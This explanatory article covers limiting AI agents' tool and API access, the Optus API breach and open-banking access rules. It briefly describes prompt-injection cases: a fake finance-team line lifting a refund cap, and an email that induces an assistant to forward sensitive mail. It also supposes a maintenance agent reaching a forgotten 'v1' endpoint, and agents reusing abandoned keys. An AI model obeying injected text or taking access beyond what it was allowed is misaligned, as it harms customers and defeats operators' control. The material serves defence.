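# Controlling AI agents' access to tools and APIs before launch

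## How an AI agent gets access to tools and APIs

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with limited human supervision. The model only produces text, so the agent has to call a tool to search a company's files, send an email or refund a customer. A tool is a function that a developer has made available to the agent. Many tools call an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or actions from another. An API consists of endpoints, which are addresses that each handle one kind of request, such as reading an order or deleting a record. Most important endpoints refuse a request without a credential, which is a secret or cryptographic proof such as a key, token or certificate.

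Programs called APIs, and people controlled which program could do what, long before AI agents existed. In a conventional program, a developer writes each call in advance, so anyone who reads the code can list what the program will do, but an agent's model chooses its calls as it runs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to restrict an agent to what it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Someone still has to choose the agent's tools, credentials and limits before launch, or leave them at their defaults.

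### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that order 4417, which cost $60, never arrived, and asks for the money back.

The shop's application, an ordinary program, sends the model this message along with the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, with a name, a description and the permitted inputs for each. The easiest way to control access is to leave a tool off this list. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the usual mistake, in which a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made connector that can also change and delete them. A short list helps only if the tools on it are narrow. A tool that runs any command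 on the computer can do most of what the missing tools would have done, so OWASP advises developers to write a more specific one instead, such as a file-writing tool. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though the reason it gives is accuracy, not security.

The model responds with a proposed tool call, a small block of structured text containing the name of the refund tool, the order number 4417 and the amount 60. No money has moved at this point, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*. Developers can constrain the form of the proposal, for example by requiring the amount to be a number, but that rule would accept 6,000 as well as 60. They can also prevent the model from setting some values at all. If the application already has the number of the order the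 customer is looking at, OpenAI recommends a refund tool with no order field, so that the code supplies the number. The model then cannot refund the wrong order, whether by mistake or because someone has tricked it.

Next, the application decides whether to run the action the model has proposed. It may apply a policy check, in which ordinary software outside the model uses a rule to allow or refuse each proposed action. It may also hold the action until a member of staff approves it, as OWASP recommends for high-impact actions. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post on agents and identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests click "allow" by reflex. The shop would do better to send its staff only the refunds that are large or unusual.

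Some tool calls never pass through the shop's program. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and one request can set off several searches before the application receives a response. The application usually can't intervene before such a tool runs, so the developer's main decision is whether to enable it.

If the refund passes, the application attaches a credential and sends the request to the payment provider's refund endpoint. The model doesn't need to see that credential, because it receives only the tool's description and the result, not the code in between. However, Fisher and Galluzzo note that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent looking for a way to finish its task may pick up an abandoned one and gain access nobody meant it to have.

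The provider's software at the endpoint checks who is making the request (authentication) and whether that party may do what it asks (authorisation). It can also compare the refund amount with a ceiling, count the refunds made in the past hour and look up whether the shop has already refunded order 4417. A policy check in the shop's application could do much of the same, but it covers only requests that go through the application. If the agent got hold of the key and called the endpoint directly, it would bypass the shop's check, though the provider's ceiling would still apply.

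The endpoint returns a result, and the application adds it to the conversation. The model then either writes to the customer or proposes another call, and the cycle repeats. The developers control how much of each result the model receives. It needs confirmation that the refund went through, but not the customer's full payment record. They should also treat results with some suspicion, because a stranger may have written the order note or email that a tool fetches for the model to read.

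### Why a rule in the prompt is weaker

The shop's developers could write in the system prompt that the agent must never refund more than $100. OpenAI tells developers to use the system prompt to explain when to call each function and when not to, and the rule would work on most days. But the model receives the rule as text, alongside the customer's message and anything else the agent has read. This leaves room for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads and causes it to act against its user's or operator's wishes. For example, a complaint might include a line, supposedly from the shop's finance team, that lifts the limit for the day. The model may ignore the line or obey it, and testing before launch can't show how it would respond to every wording an attacker could try.

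An attacker isn't even necessary. OWASP lists invented facts and badly written but innocent prompts among the causes of damaging actions.

When the endpoint enforces the same rule, it compares the requested amount with the limit. It receives only a credential, an order number and an amount, so a request for $6,000 fails whatever the customer told the agent. This supports OWASP's advice to put authorisation in the systems that the agent calls, check every request there against policy, and not rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed.

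Prompt injection is still first on OWASP's list of risks for applications that use language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, rose from sixth in the 2025 edition to third in 2026. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, says the new edition is the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. He concludes that the work is to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

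An endpoint check cannot verify that the parcel went missing, so a $60 refund on a false claim satisfies every rule. The model or a person still has to judge the claim, and the check only limits how much a bad judgement can cost.

### Keys, tokens and grants

How much the endpoint can enforce depends a good deal on the credential. The simplest kind is an API key, a fixed string that a service issues and a program sends with each request. NIST concedes that using a key is also the quickest way to get an agent working. But a key typically gives access to everything the API offers, and any person or program with a copy can use it.

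A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, without proof that the holder is the rightful user. It can carry a scope, the set of actions or data that a credential permits. The Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession standard ties the token to a private cryptographic key and requires the sender to sign each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot produce the signature. A short-lived credential limits the damage from a stolen token by expiring after minutes or hours. Fisher and Galluzzo observe that companies often run agents that exist only briefly, but don't always recognize that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

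Tokens often come from OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password. Say someone wants an assistant to summarise their email. The assistant sends them to the mail provider's login page, where they sign in, see what access the assistant is requesting and approve it. The provider issues the assistant a token limited to that access. This approval is an OAuth grant, and the user can withdraw it later without changing their password. OAuth is also the main method of authorisation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

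OWASP describes an attack on an email assistant whose developer has chosen a connector that can send mail as well as read it. An attacker sends the user an email that induces the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. With a read-only scope, the attack fails at the last step because the mail provider rejects any request to send, whatever the model proposes. A connector without a send function would also stop the attack, as would requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. Of these three controls, only the read-only scope still works if the developer later switches to a more capable connector and forgets about the change.

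The read-only scope applies least privilege, the principle that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, for only as long as it requires it. The principle is widely accepted in security but awkward to apply to agents. Traditional scopes are coarse. A payment service may offer only a scope that permits refunds in general, when the shop wants to permit one refund of up to $100 on order 4417. NIST points to a newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a program request permission in that kind of detail. Even then, someone has to know what the agent will need. This is fairly easy to specify for a refund agent, but it may not be for an agent told to "sort out the billing problems", and Booth and colleagues left that question open for public comment.

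### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can act under a person's login or under an identity of its own. Using a person's login is convenient because an agent started on a developer's laptop runs under the developer's account and can immediately do everything the developer can do. But the logs then record the agent's actions as the developer's. NIST objects that this destroys accountability, and points to payments and health records, where an organisation must be able to prove who did what. The company also can't stop the agent by blocking the account without locking out the employee.

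An agent with its own identity has its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. Staff can see in the logs what the agent did, restrict it, and shut it off without affecting anything else.

An agent with a separate identity can still be unsafe. Suppose the shop gives its agent an account that can read every customer's orders, because any customer might write in. One customer asks about another's order and gives a plausible excuse. The agent makes the request with its own valid credential, the endpoint approves it, and the first customer learns what the other bought and where they live. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program is induced to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. OWASP describes the underlying fault as a tool meant to serve one user but connected through a general account with high privileges.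 The remedy is for each request to identify both the agent and the customer it is acting for, so that the endpoint can refuse anything the customer could not have requested directly. Booth and colleagues include this kind of delegation among the subjects of NIST's planned project.

Controlling access is harder when the agent belongs to the customer. If a shopper gives their password to a personal AI assistant, the shop may be unable to tell the assistant from the shopper, and it has no control over how the assistant is configured.

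### What the limits are worth in money

In the worst case, the refund agent issues improper refunds as fast as it can until someone notices. Its credential permits only refunds, and the payment provider limits it to $100 a refund and 20 refunds an hour. If staff detect the problem after 6 hours and revoke the credential at once, the largest possible loss is $100 × 20 × 6, or $12,000.

We can now remove the limits one at a time. We assume that the shop's most expensive product costs $1,500, that the provider won't refund more than the customer paid, and that the agent can issue one refund per second when nothing slows it down.

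| Limits in force | Six hours of refunds | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap and rate limit | $100 × 20 × 6 | $12,000 |
| Rate limit, no cap | $1,500 × 20 × 6 | $180,000 |
| Cap, no rate limit | $100 × 3,600 × 6 | $2,160,000 |
| Neither | $1,500 × 3,600 × 6 | $32,400,000 |

A small shop would run out of orders to refund, or out of money, well before its losses reached the figures at the bottom of the table. But on these assumptions, losing the cap multiplies the loss by 15, and losing the rate limit multiplies it by 180. With software, the number of bad payments can matter far more than the size of each one, which is what people tend to think of first.

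The formula has no term for scope because it applies only when the key's scope limits the agent to refunds. If the same key can also send money to a new bank account, the refund cap and rate limit don't apply to those transfers, and the loss could reach the whole balance. If the key gives access to the account settings, the agent might be able to raise the cap itself.

The $12,000 maximum depends on details that are easy to get wrong. The rate limit has to cover any 60-minute period. If the counter resets on the hour, six hours that begin at 12:59 fall across seven clock hours, and the maximum rises to 140 refunds, or $14,000. The limit also has to apply to the agent as a whole, because five copies with separate allowances could lose $60,000. The six hours are a guess about how soon someone will notice the problem. If it starts in the evening and nobody looks for 14 hours, the loss could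 reach $28,000. OWASP therefore classes rate limits and monitoring as measures that contain damage rather than prevent it.

Tighter limits also delay some legitimate refunds. A customer with an honest claim for $250 must wait for a member of staff, and 20 refunds an hour may be too few after a bad week for deliveries. The shop has to set limits that fit its ordinary trade before launch, so that the first bad day costs $12,000 rather than $2 million.

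### How many companies have settled this

*AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article for the trade site Help Net Security, reports the main results of a 2026 survey by Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs. Postman questioned nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. A quarter of the organisations already have agents calling their APIs in production, but about four in ten respondents have not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents. Three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program, and about a third have given every agent its own identity.

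The figures for keeping track of agents are worse. A third have no formal process for managing their agents, fewer than a quarter keep a list of the agents they run, and only 9% have a process for retiring one. In the refund example, a company with no list and a shared key may take much longer than six hours to find which program is issuing the refunds, and may then hesitate to revoke a key that other systems depend on.

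Postman asks companies how "API-first" they are, meaning whether they design an API before the software around it. Those that call themselves API-first are more likely to keep a list of their agents, name an owner for each and give each one an identity. Yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of companies that are not API-first at all. Pogorelec connects this with the larger number of agents that API-first companies run, which seems right but incomplete. A company without agents can't share credentials with them, so part of the gap may just reflect which companies have agents at all. A company may also do both, giving some agents their own identity while older or more hurried projects use shared credentials.

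The survey doesn't establish which of these explanations is right. Postman's researchers say that it shows correlation, not cause, and that the API-first group leans towards executives and directors, who may have a more optimistic or less detailed view than the engineers who issue the keys.

Postman also has a commercial reason to ask about missing controls and publicise the answers. *Enterprises* (Chehab, 2026), a post on its blog, promotes Postman's product Passport, which manages agents' access to APIs, as a solution to the uncontrolled spread of credentials. This motive is less likely to explain the API-first result, because Postman has long promoted API-first development and the figure doesn't help its case.

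## API sprawl and the forgotten interface at Optus

Companies were losing track of their APIs long before they had AI agents to call them. API sprawl occurs when an organisation has more APIs than it can list, own, secure and retire. It usually results from many decisions that each look reasonable on their own.

Suppose the online shop from the refund example wrote its first order-lookup endpoint years ago, for a mobile app. Another team later builds a new one for the website and adds a check that customers see only their own orders. Some customers never update the app, so the shop keeps both endpoints running. The developer who wrote the original leaves the company. When the last customer deletes the old app, nobody at the shop notices, and the original endpoint keeps returning any order to anyone with a login.

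Teams have more reason to leave an old interface running than to remove it. They get credit for publishing interfaces, and keeping an old one running costs very little. Switching it off takes work and may break a program that everyone had forgotten, and whoever switched it off then gets the blame. The work is more tedious than difficult. Someone has to search the logs for programs that still call the endpoint, give their owners a date, turn the endpoint off for an hour to find the owners who ignored the warning, and then remove it along with its web address and credentials. This tends not to happen unless a manager assigns it to someone.

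A shadow API is an interface that is running but missing from the organisation's records. A zombie API is one that the organisation has stopped using or maintaining but never switched off. The shop's old endpoint is a zombie, and also a shadow API if it has dropped out of the records. A company can find its listed zombies by checking who needs each entry in its inventory. It has to look for shadow APIs elsewhere, such as in network traffic, source code, cloud accounts and public registers of web addresses.

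### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP publishes a separate list of the ten main security risks for APIs. Poor record-keeping ranked ninth in both the 2019 edition, as "Improper Assets Management", and the 2023 edition, as "Improper Inventory Management". Both editions give much the same core advice. They tell companies to record every machine that hosts an API, whether it is for production or testing, who should be able to reach it and which version it runs, and to have a plan for retiring each version. The 2023 edition added advice to track the sensitive data that APIs share with third parties and the business reason for sharing it.

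In one of OWASP's examples, a social network limits how often anyone can guess the six-digit code for resetting a password. A separate component in front of the official API enforces the limit. A researcher finds a test version of the same API at another address, without that component, and can try codes there until one works.

Poor inventory ranks ninth on OWASP's list. The top places in both editions go to failures of authorisation and authentication, which are usually what lets an attacker in. A poor inventory makes these failures last longer, because nobody tests or repairs a forgotten interface. OWASP advises companies that improve the security of a new version to decide whether to make the same improvement to older versions or withdraw them.

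NIST's more recent *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (SP 800-228; Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) separates the controls a company needs before an API runs from those it needs while the API is running. Beforehand, developers should write a specification in a standard, machine-readable format that sets out each endpoint, the values it accepts and what it returns. The company should also enter the API in an inventory. Once the API is running, the company should encrypt its traffic, authenticate and authorise both the calling program and the user behind it, check requests against the specification, limit their rate and monitor the results.

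Much of the later checking depends on this preparation. Software can't reject a malformed request unless someone has defined a correct one, and traffic to an endpoint that has no specification is a good sign of a shadow API. A specification helps less against zombie APIs, since an attacker can send a well-formed request to an interface that should no longer exist.

### How the interface at Optus was left open

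Optus is an Australian telecommunications company owned by Singapore Telecommunications. In September 2022 an attacker took the personal data of about 9.5 million of its current and former customers, equal to roughly 36% of Australia's population. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), later sued Optus in the Federal Court. The most detailed public account of the breach is ACMA's statement of claim, which became public in June 2024 with some names of systems and technologies blacked out. The sequence that follows is what ACMA alleges.

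Optus had built APIs that let customers retrieve their own data after logging in. Programs could reach these APIs through the main Optus website or through a subdomain (a separate address under the same name), which ACMA calls the "target domain". In September 2018 Optus released a code change that had gone through review and testing but contained an error that made one of the access controls ineffective on both routes.

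In June 2020 both routes became reachable from the internet with the error in place. *Optus breach occurred due to a coding error alleges ACMA* reports that, according to the filing, the subdomain had faced the internet since 20 April 2017, at first with its APIs secured. The two dates are compatible if the faulty code reached the public version of the subdomain only in 2020, which would also fit ACMA's description of when the danger began.

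Optus noticed and repaired the error on its main website in August 2021. *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error* (Crozier, 2024) reports from the filing that Optus did not find or repair the same error on the subdomain. Between 17 and 20 September 2022, the attacker bypassed the faulty control on the subdomain and sent requests to the APIs, which returned customers' records. Optus took the endpoint offline on 21 September.

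By then nobody needed the subdomain, but sources differ on how long it had been dormant. Clark (2024) writes in *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach* that it had been dormant since 2017. In *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures*, Abbott (2024) quotes ACMA's filing as saying that Optus let it "sit dormant and vulnerable to attack for two years". The filing is the better source, and its figure is close to the 27 months between the exposure and the attack.

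The stolen records included names, dates of birth, phone numbers and email addresses. ACMA's case concerns the 3.6 million people who were active mobile subscribers at the time. The stolen records also included home addresses for more than 3.1 million of them and details of an identity document, such as a passport or driver's licence, for more than 2.4 million. Data on about 10,200 customers appeared on the dark web. Crozier reports that Optus has reimbursed 20,071 current and former customers for the cost of replacing their documents.

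### What Optus accepts and what it disputes

Optus accepts that the attacker used a vulnerability caused by "a historical coding error". That settles a question from the first days after the breach, when the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that anyone could use the API without logging in and Optus denied it. According to ACMA, Optus had access controls, but one of them had not worked for four years. Checking only whether the interface had an access control would therefore have missed the fault.

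Optus calls the vulnerability "previously unknown", which seems at odds with its repair of the error on the main site in August 2021. The description could still be accurate if Optus didn't realise that the error also affected the subdomain.

ACMA and Optus also disagree about the attacker's skill. ACMA says the attack required no inside knowledge and was "carried out through a simple process of trial and error". Optus's interim chief executive, Michael Venter, described a determined criminal who got around authentication and detection controls by imitating normal customer activity and switching between tens of thousands of internet addresses.

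If each request returned one customer's record, 9.5 million records in four days is about 27 requests a second. Spread over 20,000 addresses, that is only about five an hour from each, so Venter has a point, because a limit on each address would probably have missed the attack. But the total was enormous for an interface that no customer was supposed to be using, and an alarm on the subdomain's overall traffic would not have needed to recognise the attacker. Optus may have been counting API traffic across both routes, in which case real customers' requests through the main website would have helped to hide the traffic on the subdomain.

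ACMA wrote its claim without the forensic report that Optus had commissioned from the accounting firm Deloitte. Optus tried to keep the report confidential as legal advice, but the court refused, partly because an Optus press release had said the report would help inform the response to the breach. Capital Brief's *ACMA presses for Optus data breach report in Federal Court* records that Optus had still not given ACMA the report at the first case management hearing. The report may confirm or correct ACMA's chronology.

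The Australian Information Commissioner, who enforces privacy law, opened a second case in August 2025. The Commissioner alleges that Optus failed to take reasonable steps to protect personal information between about 17 October 2019 and 20 September 2022 (Pollock, 2025, *OAIC takes Optus to court over 2022 data breach*). That period begins eight months before the June 2020 exposure, so the case presumably goes beyond the faulty subdomain. According to iTnews' *Optus to answer privacy court case stemming from 2022 data breach*, the complaint is that Optus did not manage its security risks in proportion to its size and the volume of data it held.

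Both regulators count alleged breaches per customer. ACMA alleges 3.6 million, a number Optus said in a stock exchange notice that it would dispute, according to iTnews' *Optus reins in speculation of data breach penalty size*. The Commissioner alleges one for each of the 9.5 million people affected, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. The maximum penalty for each breach of the privacy law at the time was A$2.22 million. The A$50 million maximum introduced in December 2022 does not apply to earlier conduct, according to Insurance Business' *Optus sued over massive customer data breach allegations*. Multiplying A$2.22 million by 9.5 million gives a theoretical ceiling of about A$21 trillion, several times Australia's annual economic output. That total is useless as a forecast, but when breaches are counted this way, the maximum penalty depends more on the number of records behind an interface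 than on the number of mistakes that left it open.

In August 2025 both cases and a separate class action by customers were before the courts. Optus had said it would defend ACMA's case and consider the Commissioner's claims before responding. It is unclear whether either regulator had won a judgment or settled by late 2026. Optus has admitted the coding error, but the missed opportunities and the breaches of law remain allegations.

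### Which checks would have caught it

ACMA identifies three occasions when Optus could have found the error: the release in 2018, the exposure in 2020 and the repair in 2021. A different kind of check would have caught it each time.

Before releasing the change, Optus needed to test that the API refused unauthorized requests. Developers naturally test whether a feature works for the people entitled to use it. To test an access control, they also have to send requests with no login, with an expired login, and with one customer's login for another customer's data, and block the release if any of these requests returns data. The attacker allegedly succeeded by trial and error, so a modest set of these tests would probably have exposed the fault, though testers could have missed it if the control failed only for an unusual form of request. Optus did review and test the change, so a rule that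 merely required testing would have made no difference.

Optus could have used a much simpler check, requiring a named owner and a current user who needs the interface before opening it to the internet. If the subdomain had no users in June 2020, it would have failed this check and stayed closed, even if nobody knew about the coding error. If it still had a few users then but lost them soon afterwards, it would have passed, and Optus would have needed to repeat the check every few months, as a retirement process does.

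The missed repair is the hardest to excuse, if the allegation is correct. In 2018 the engineers would have had to anticipate a mistake, but by August 2021 they had found one on the main website. They could have searched for every other place that used the same control, or sent the request that revealed the fault to each of the company's other public addresses. Either way they needed a complete list of those addresses. OWASP's advice on old versions, available since 2019, was to repair the other copy or withdraw it, and withdrawing an interface that nobody used would have cost Optus almost nothing.

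Monitoring could still have limited the damage after these failures. Optus was losing 27 records a second. If an alarm had flagged the unexpected traffic to the subdomain and someone had shut it down within an hour, the loss would have been about 100,000 records instead of 9.5 million, though still a serious breach.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

Companies can manage agents much as they should manage APIs, by listing each agent with its owner, purpose and credentials, and shutting it down when that purpose ends. Few have a process for this, according to Postman's survey. Shutting an agent down also means revoking its keys, which can keep working after the agent is gone, and cancelling any schedule that starts it.

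The lesson of August 2021 applies to agents too. A company that finds one agent with overly broad permissions should look for every other agent built from the same template or using the same connector. It can do this in an afternoon if it has an inventory of its agents, but otherwise it may never finish.

But an inventory entry reveals less about an agent than about an API. An API runs fixed code, so engineers can test how it handles a request and rely on the result until someone changes the code or its surroundings. At Optus, the code changed in 2018 and its surroundings changed in 2020, and each change was a reason to test again. An agent, however, may call different endpoints on two attempts at the same task, with no new release in between to prompt a test.

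An agent can also look for interfaces on its own. Suppose the shop has a maintenance agent with a tool that sends a request to any web address. The agent tries the new endpoint for orders and gets an error. It notices "v2" in the address, tries "v1" instead, and gets the order it wanted, along with access to every other customer's orders. The agent had a valid login and was trying to finish its job, but no developer had planned for it to use the old endpoint. The deletion of a database at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 also began with an agent on an ordinary task.

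Forgotten interfaces have always had some protection because few people would spend an evening guessing their addresses. That protection was weak against a determined criminal, as Optus learned, and it is weaker against an agent inside the company that can make the guesses in seconds as part of routine work.

Because the maintenance agent's tool is so general, the shop needs an allow-list, enforced outside the model, of the addresses the agent may contact. The list blocks everything else by default, including interfaces the company has forgotten, so it works even when the inventory is incomplete. A list of permitted machines would have been enough to separate the two routes at Optus, because the subdomain had its own address. But if the shop's old and new endpoints run on the same machine, the list has to name individual endpoints.

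An allow-list for agents doesn't restrict outsiders, so the company still has to find and retire its old interfaces. Agents may make that harder. Staff often decide that an endpoint is unused because no one has called it for months, but an agent that tries old addresses leaves traffic that looks like a customer still using them. If the agent uses an employee's login, staff can't easily discount that traffic, and the company may keep the old endpoint running because of it.

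## Open banking in Europe: access rules set before the interfaces opened

Banks had trouble telling customers from programs long before AI agents could log in as people. In the 2000s, budgeting apps and payment services began asking people for their online banking passwords. Their software logged in to the bank's website as the customer and copied balances and transactions from the pages. This practice, called screen scraping, spread because it needed no help from the bank.

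A customer who shares their bank password with an app gives it far more access than it needs. A budgeting app only has to read transactions, but the password may also let it change settings or send money, and a thief who steals the password from the app can do the same. To the bank, the app's access looks like an ordinary login. The customer can't set an expiry date for that access, and to cut off one app they have to change the password, which cuts off all the others too.

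German banks' terms and conditions barred customers from entering their PINs on payment services' websites. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found that those terms broke competition law. The EU chose to make banks give outside companies access to customers' accounts, but only companies that a regulator had approved and that identified themselves. Under this arrangement, called open banking, a customer can let an approved company read their bank account or start payments from it.

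### Who could connect, and on what terms

The EU adopted its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) in 2015, and it applied from January 2018. Technical standards on authentication and secure communication followed in September 2019. Companies therefore knew the conditions of access well before most banks opened their interfaces. The rules came late for screen scraping, which had been going on for years and continued in the meantime.

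Under PSD2, a company needs a national regulator's approval to read accounts, start payments or both. It then obtains a certificate that lists its name, authorisation number, regulator and permitted services. When the company connects to a bank, the bank's software can read the certificate and refuse a payment order if the company may only read accounts. But the certificate records the company's status on the day it was issued, so if the regulator later withdraws approval, the certificate keeps working until someone revokes it or the bank checks the regulator's register.

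The customer has to pass strong customer authentication, which requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, or a phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, the bank ties the approval to a particular amount and payee, and the approval is void if either changes.

The standards also gave companies six months to test each bank's interface before it went live. Under the final compromise text of the EU's planned replacement for PSD2 (Council of the EU, 2026), banks should still let companies test an interface before its activation date, and a company waiting for approval may read the technical specifications but not access real accounts.

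In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest current-account providers to fund a common standard. The organisation that runs it, now called Open Banking Limited, keeps a directory of approved companies. It checks each company against the financial regulator's register, issues it certificates and signs a description of its software. A bank can then verify the identity of a company it has never dealt with before connecting to it.

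OAuth leaves developers many choices, some of them unsafe for payments. The UK's security profile removes most of these choices. It builds on the Financial-grade API, a specification from an industry standards body called the OpenID Foundation. The company and the bank must both present certificates, and each access token works only with the certificate of the company it was issued to, so it is not a bearer token.

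### One request from consent to expiry

Suppose a customer in Leeds wants a budgeting app to track her spending. She selects her bank in the app, which shows her what data it would access and for how long. The app's server connects to the bank, presents its certificate and registers a request with a list of permissions and an expiry date. The permissions are fairly narrow, so an app can request balances without transactions, or incoming payments without outgoing ones, which may be all a lender needs to check someone's income.

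The customer picks the accounts to share and then approves access in her bank's app through an ordinary OAuth grant. The bank then sends the budgeting company a one-time code, which the company exchanges for an access token.

Each time the company asks for data, the bank's software checks the certificate and the token, and whether the consent is still active and covers that data. If the company tries to make a payment with the same token, the request fails, because a payment needs a separate consent.

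The app can also fetch data when the customer isn't using it. In the EU, it can do this up to four times a day unless the bank agrees to more, and the customer must authenticate with the bank again every 180 days. At four reads a day, one login allows 720 unattended reads. In 2023, the EU lengthened the interval from 90 days because customers found the repeated logins a nuisance and companies lost users over them.

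The UK handled the same complaint differently. Since 2022, customers have reconfirmed their consent with the app every 90 days instead of logging in to the bank. If a customer doesn't respond, the company behind the app must stop reading the account. This is easier for customers, but the control is weaker because it depends on the company it is meant to restrain, whereas in the EU the bank can refuse the next request.

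The customer can withdraw her consent at any time, through the app or the bank, and the token then stops working. The company still has the data it already copied. Data-protection law governs what happens to that data, and the bank has no technical way to retrieve it.

### What the approach achieved and what it cost

Open Banking Limited counted more than 15 million users in the UK in July 2025, although a person with accounts at two banks may be counted twice. The EU has no comparable figure. Seven years after the technical standards took effect, the Council of the EU acknowledges a data gap "hampering any effective measurement of the actual take-up".

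There is better evidence on how strong customer authentication affects fraud than on how the interfaces do. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the technical standards, and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication often isn't required. Some of that gap may be because payments abroad are riskier for other reasons. The comparison also doesn't show whether dedicated interfaces lead to less fraud than screen scraping, which is the more relevant question here.

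Many banks were late. When UK open banking launched in January 2018, more than half of the nine providers needed extra time. In the EU, the EBA let national regulators put off enforcing strong authentication for online card payments until the end of 2020, more than 15 months after the legal deadline.

The quality of the interfaces caused a longer dispute. PSD2 gave companies access without a contract, which the Council of the EU notes made it impossible in practice for banks to charge. Banks were paying to build interfaces that helped their competitors, so they had little reason to build them well. Some made customers type in their account numbers or confirm the same consent twice. In June 2020 the EBA published an opinion on which practices were unlawful obstacles. But according to the Council, companies still face many such obstacles, and neither the market nor supervisors are sure what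 counts as one. The new law will include a list of these obstacles.

Banks and payment companies also disagreed about what should happen when an interface failed. The companies wanted to go back to using the bank's customer website. Banks thought this would allow screen scraping to continue, and the EBA also opposed making it compulsory. The European Commission insisted on a fallback, and the final standards required banks to let companies use the customer website during a failure, provided that the companies identified themselves. A bank could be exempted if it convinced its regulator that its dedicated interface was good enough, which gave banks a reason to improve it.

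The companies had a fair point, because people will use the old route if it still works and the official one is unreliable. An AI agent that has both an API and a browser with a saved password may well do the same, as the shop's maintenance agent did when it fell back on an old endpoint.

### The EU's replacement rules

A third directive (PSD3) and a Payment Services Regulation will replace PSD2. The Commission proposed them in June 2023 (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, 2026), and negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, 2026). The European Parliament's economic committee backed the regulation by 50 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026).

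The Council has since adopted its formal position on both laws. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that it did so on 29 October, by 27 votes to 0, while The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives the date as 5 November. The earlier date is more likely, since Berryman cites the Council's own voting results and was writing on 2 November. The committee approved the text again on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so most of it won't take effect before the autumn of 2028, more than five years after the proposal.

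The new text bans access without proper identification "in any circumstances". Banks must give customers a dashboard that shows which companies have continuing access, what data it covers and why, and lets customers withdraw that access. Banks may not use the dashboard to discourage people from using a competitor. The EBA will write standards on performance, uptime and fallback mechanisms, according to Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR*, so the argument over fallback mechanisms may continue.

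Customers will also be able to limit how much can leave their account in one payment or over a period such as a week. If they raise the limit online or by phone, the increase takes effect after a delay, which is four hours by default. They can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is delayed too. These delays address a weakness in the earlier refund example, where a key with access to account settings could have been used to raise its own cap.

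The delay exists because of a kind of fraud that PSD2's access rules could not stop. A criminal phones a customer, pretends to be from the bank and persuades them to send money. Every check succeeds because the real customer approves the payment on their own phone. Under the new regulation, the bank must refund a consumer who falls for this unless it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. The Portugal Brief notes that the refund does not cover payments to someone posing as a relative, a courier or an investment adviser.

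Under the Council's text, a record of strong authentication isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised a payment. If a bank and a payment company were both involved, the customer can claim the refund from the bank, and the two then divide the loss according to the parts of the transaction each controlled.

### The US rule on consumer financial data

The United States has tried to set similar rules but has not yet succeeded. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not issue a final rule until October 2024. CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) requires banks to provide customers' data to them and to third parties they have authorised. Third-party access ends after a year unless the customer renews it, and the CFPB said that revoking it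 must be simple. The largest institutions were to comply by 1 April 2026 and the smallest by 2030.

The first deadline passed without taking effect. A federal court had frozen the compliance dates in 2025, according to the Southwest Public Policy Institute, an advocacy group that opposes the rule. By then the CFPB had asked for its own rule to be struck down and then, in July 2025, decided to rewrite it instead, as Cooley's *CFPB Reconsiders Section 1033 Rule* (2025) describes.

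CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights* lists four issues that the bureau reopened in August 2025: who may act as a consumer's "representative", who pays for access, data security, and privacy. The bureau had planned to change the rule quickly and take comments afterwards, but it switched to the slower ordinary procedure in January 2026, according to CU Times' *CFPB shifts to full rulemaking for Section 1033 rewrite* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the new proposal went to the White House for review in August 2026 and that its contents were still secret.

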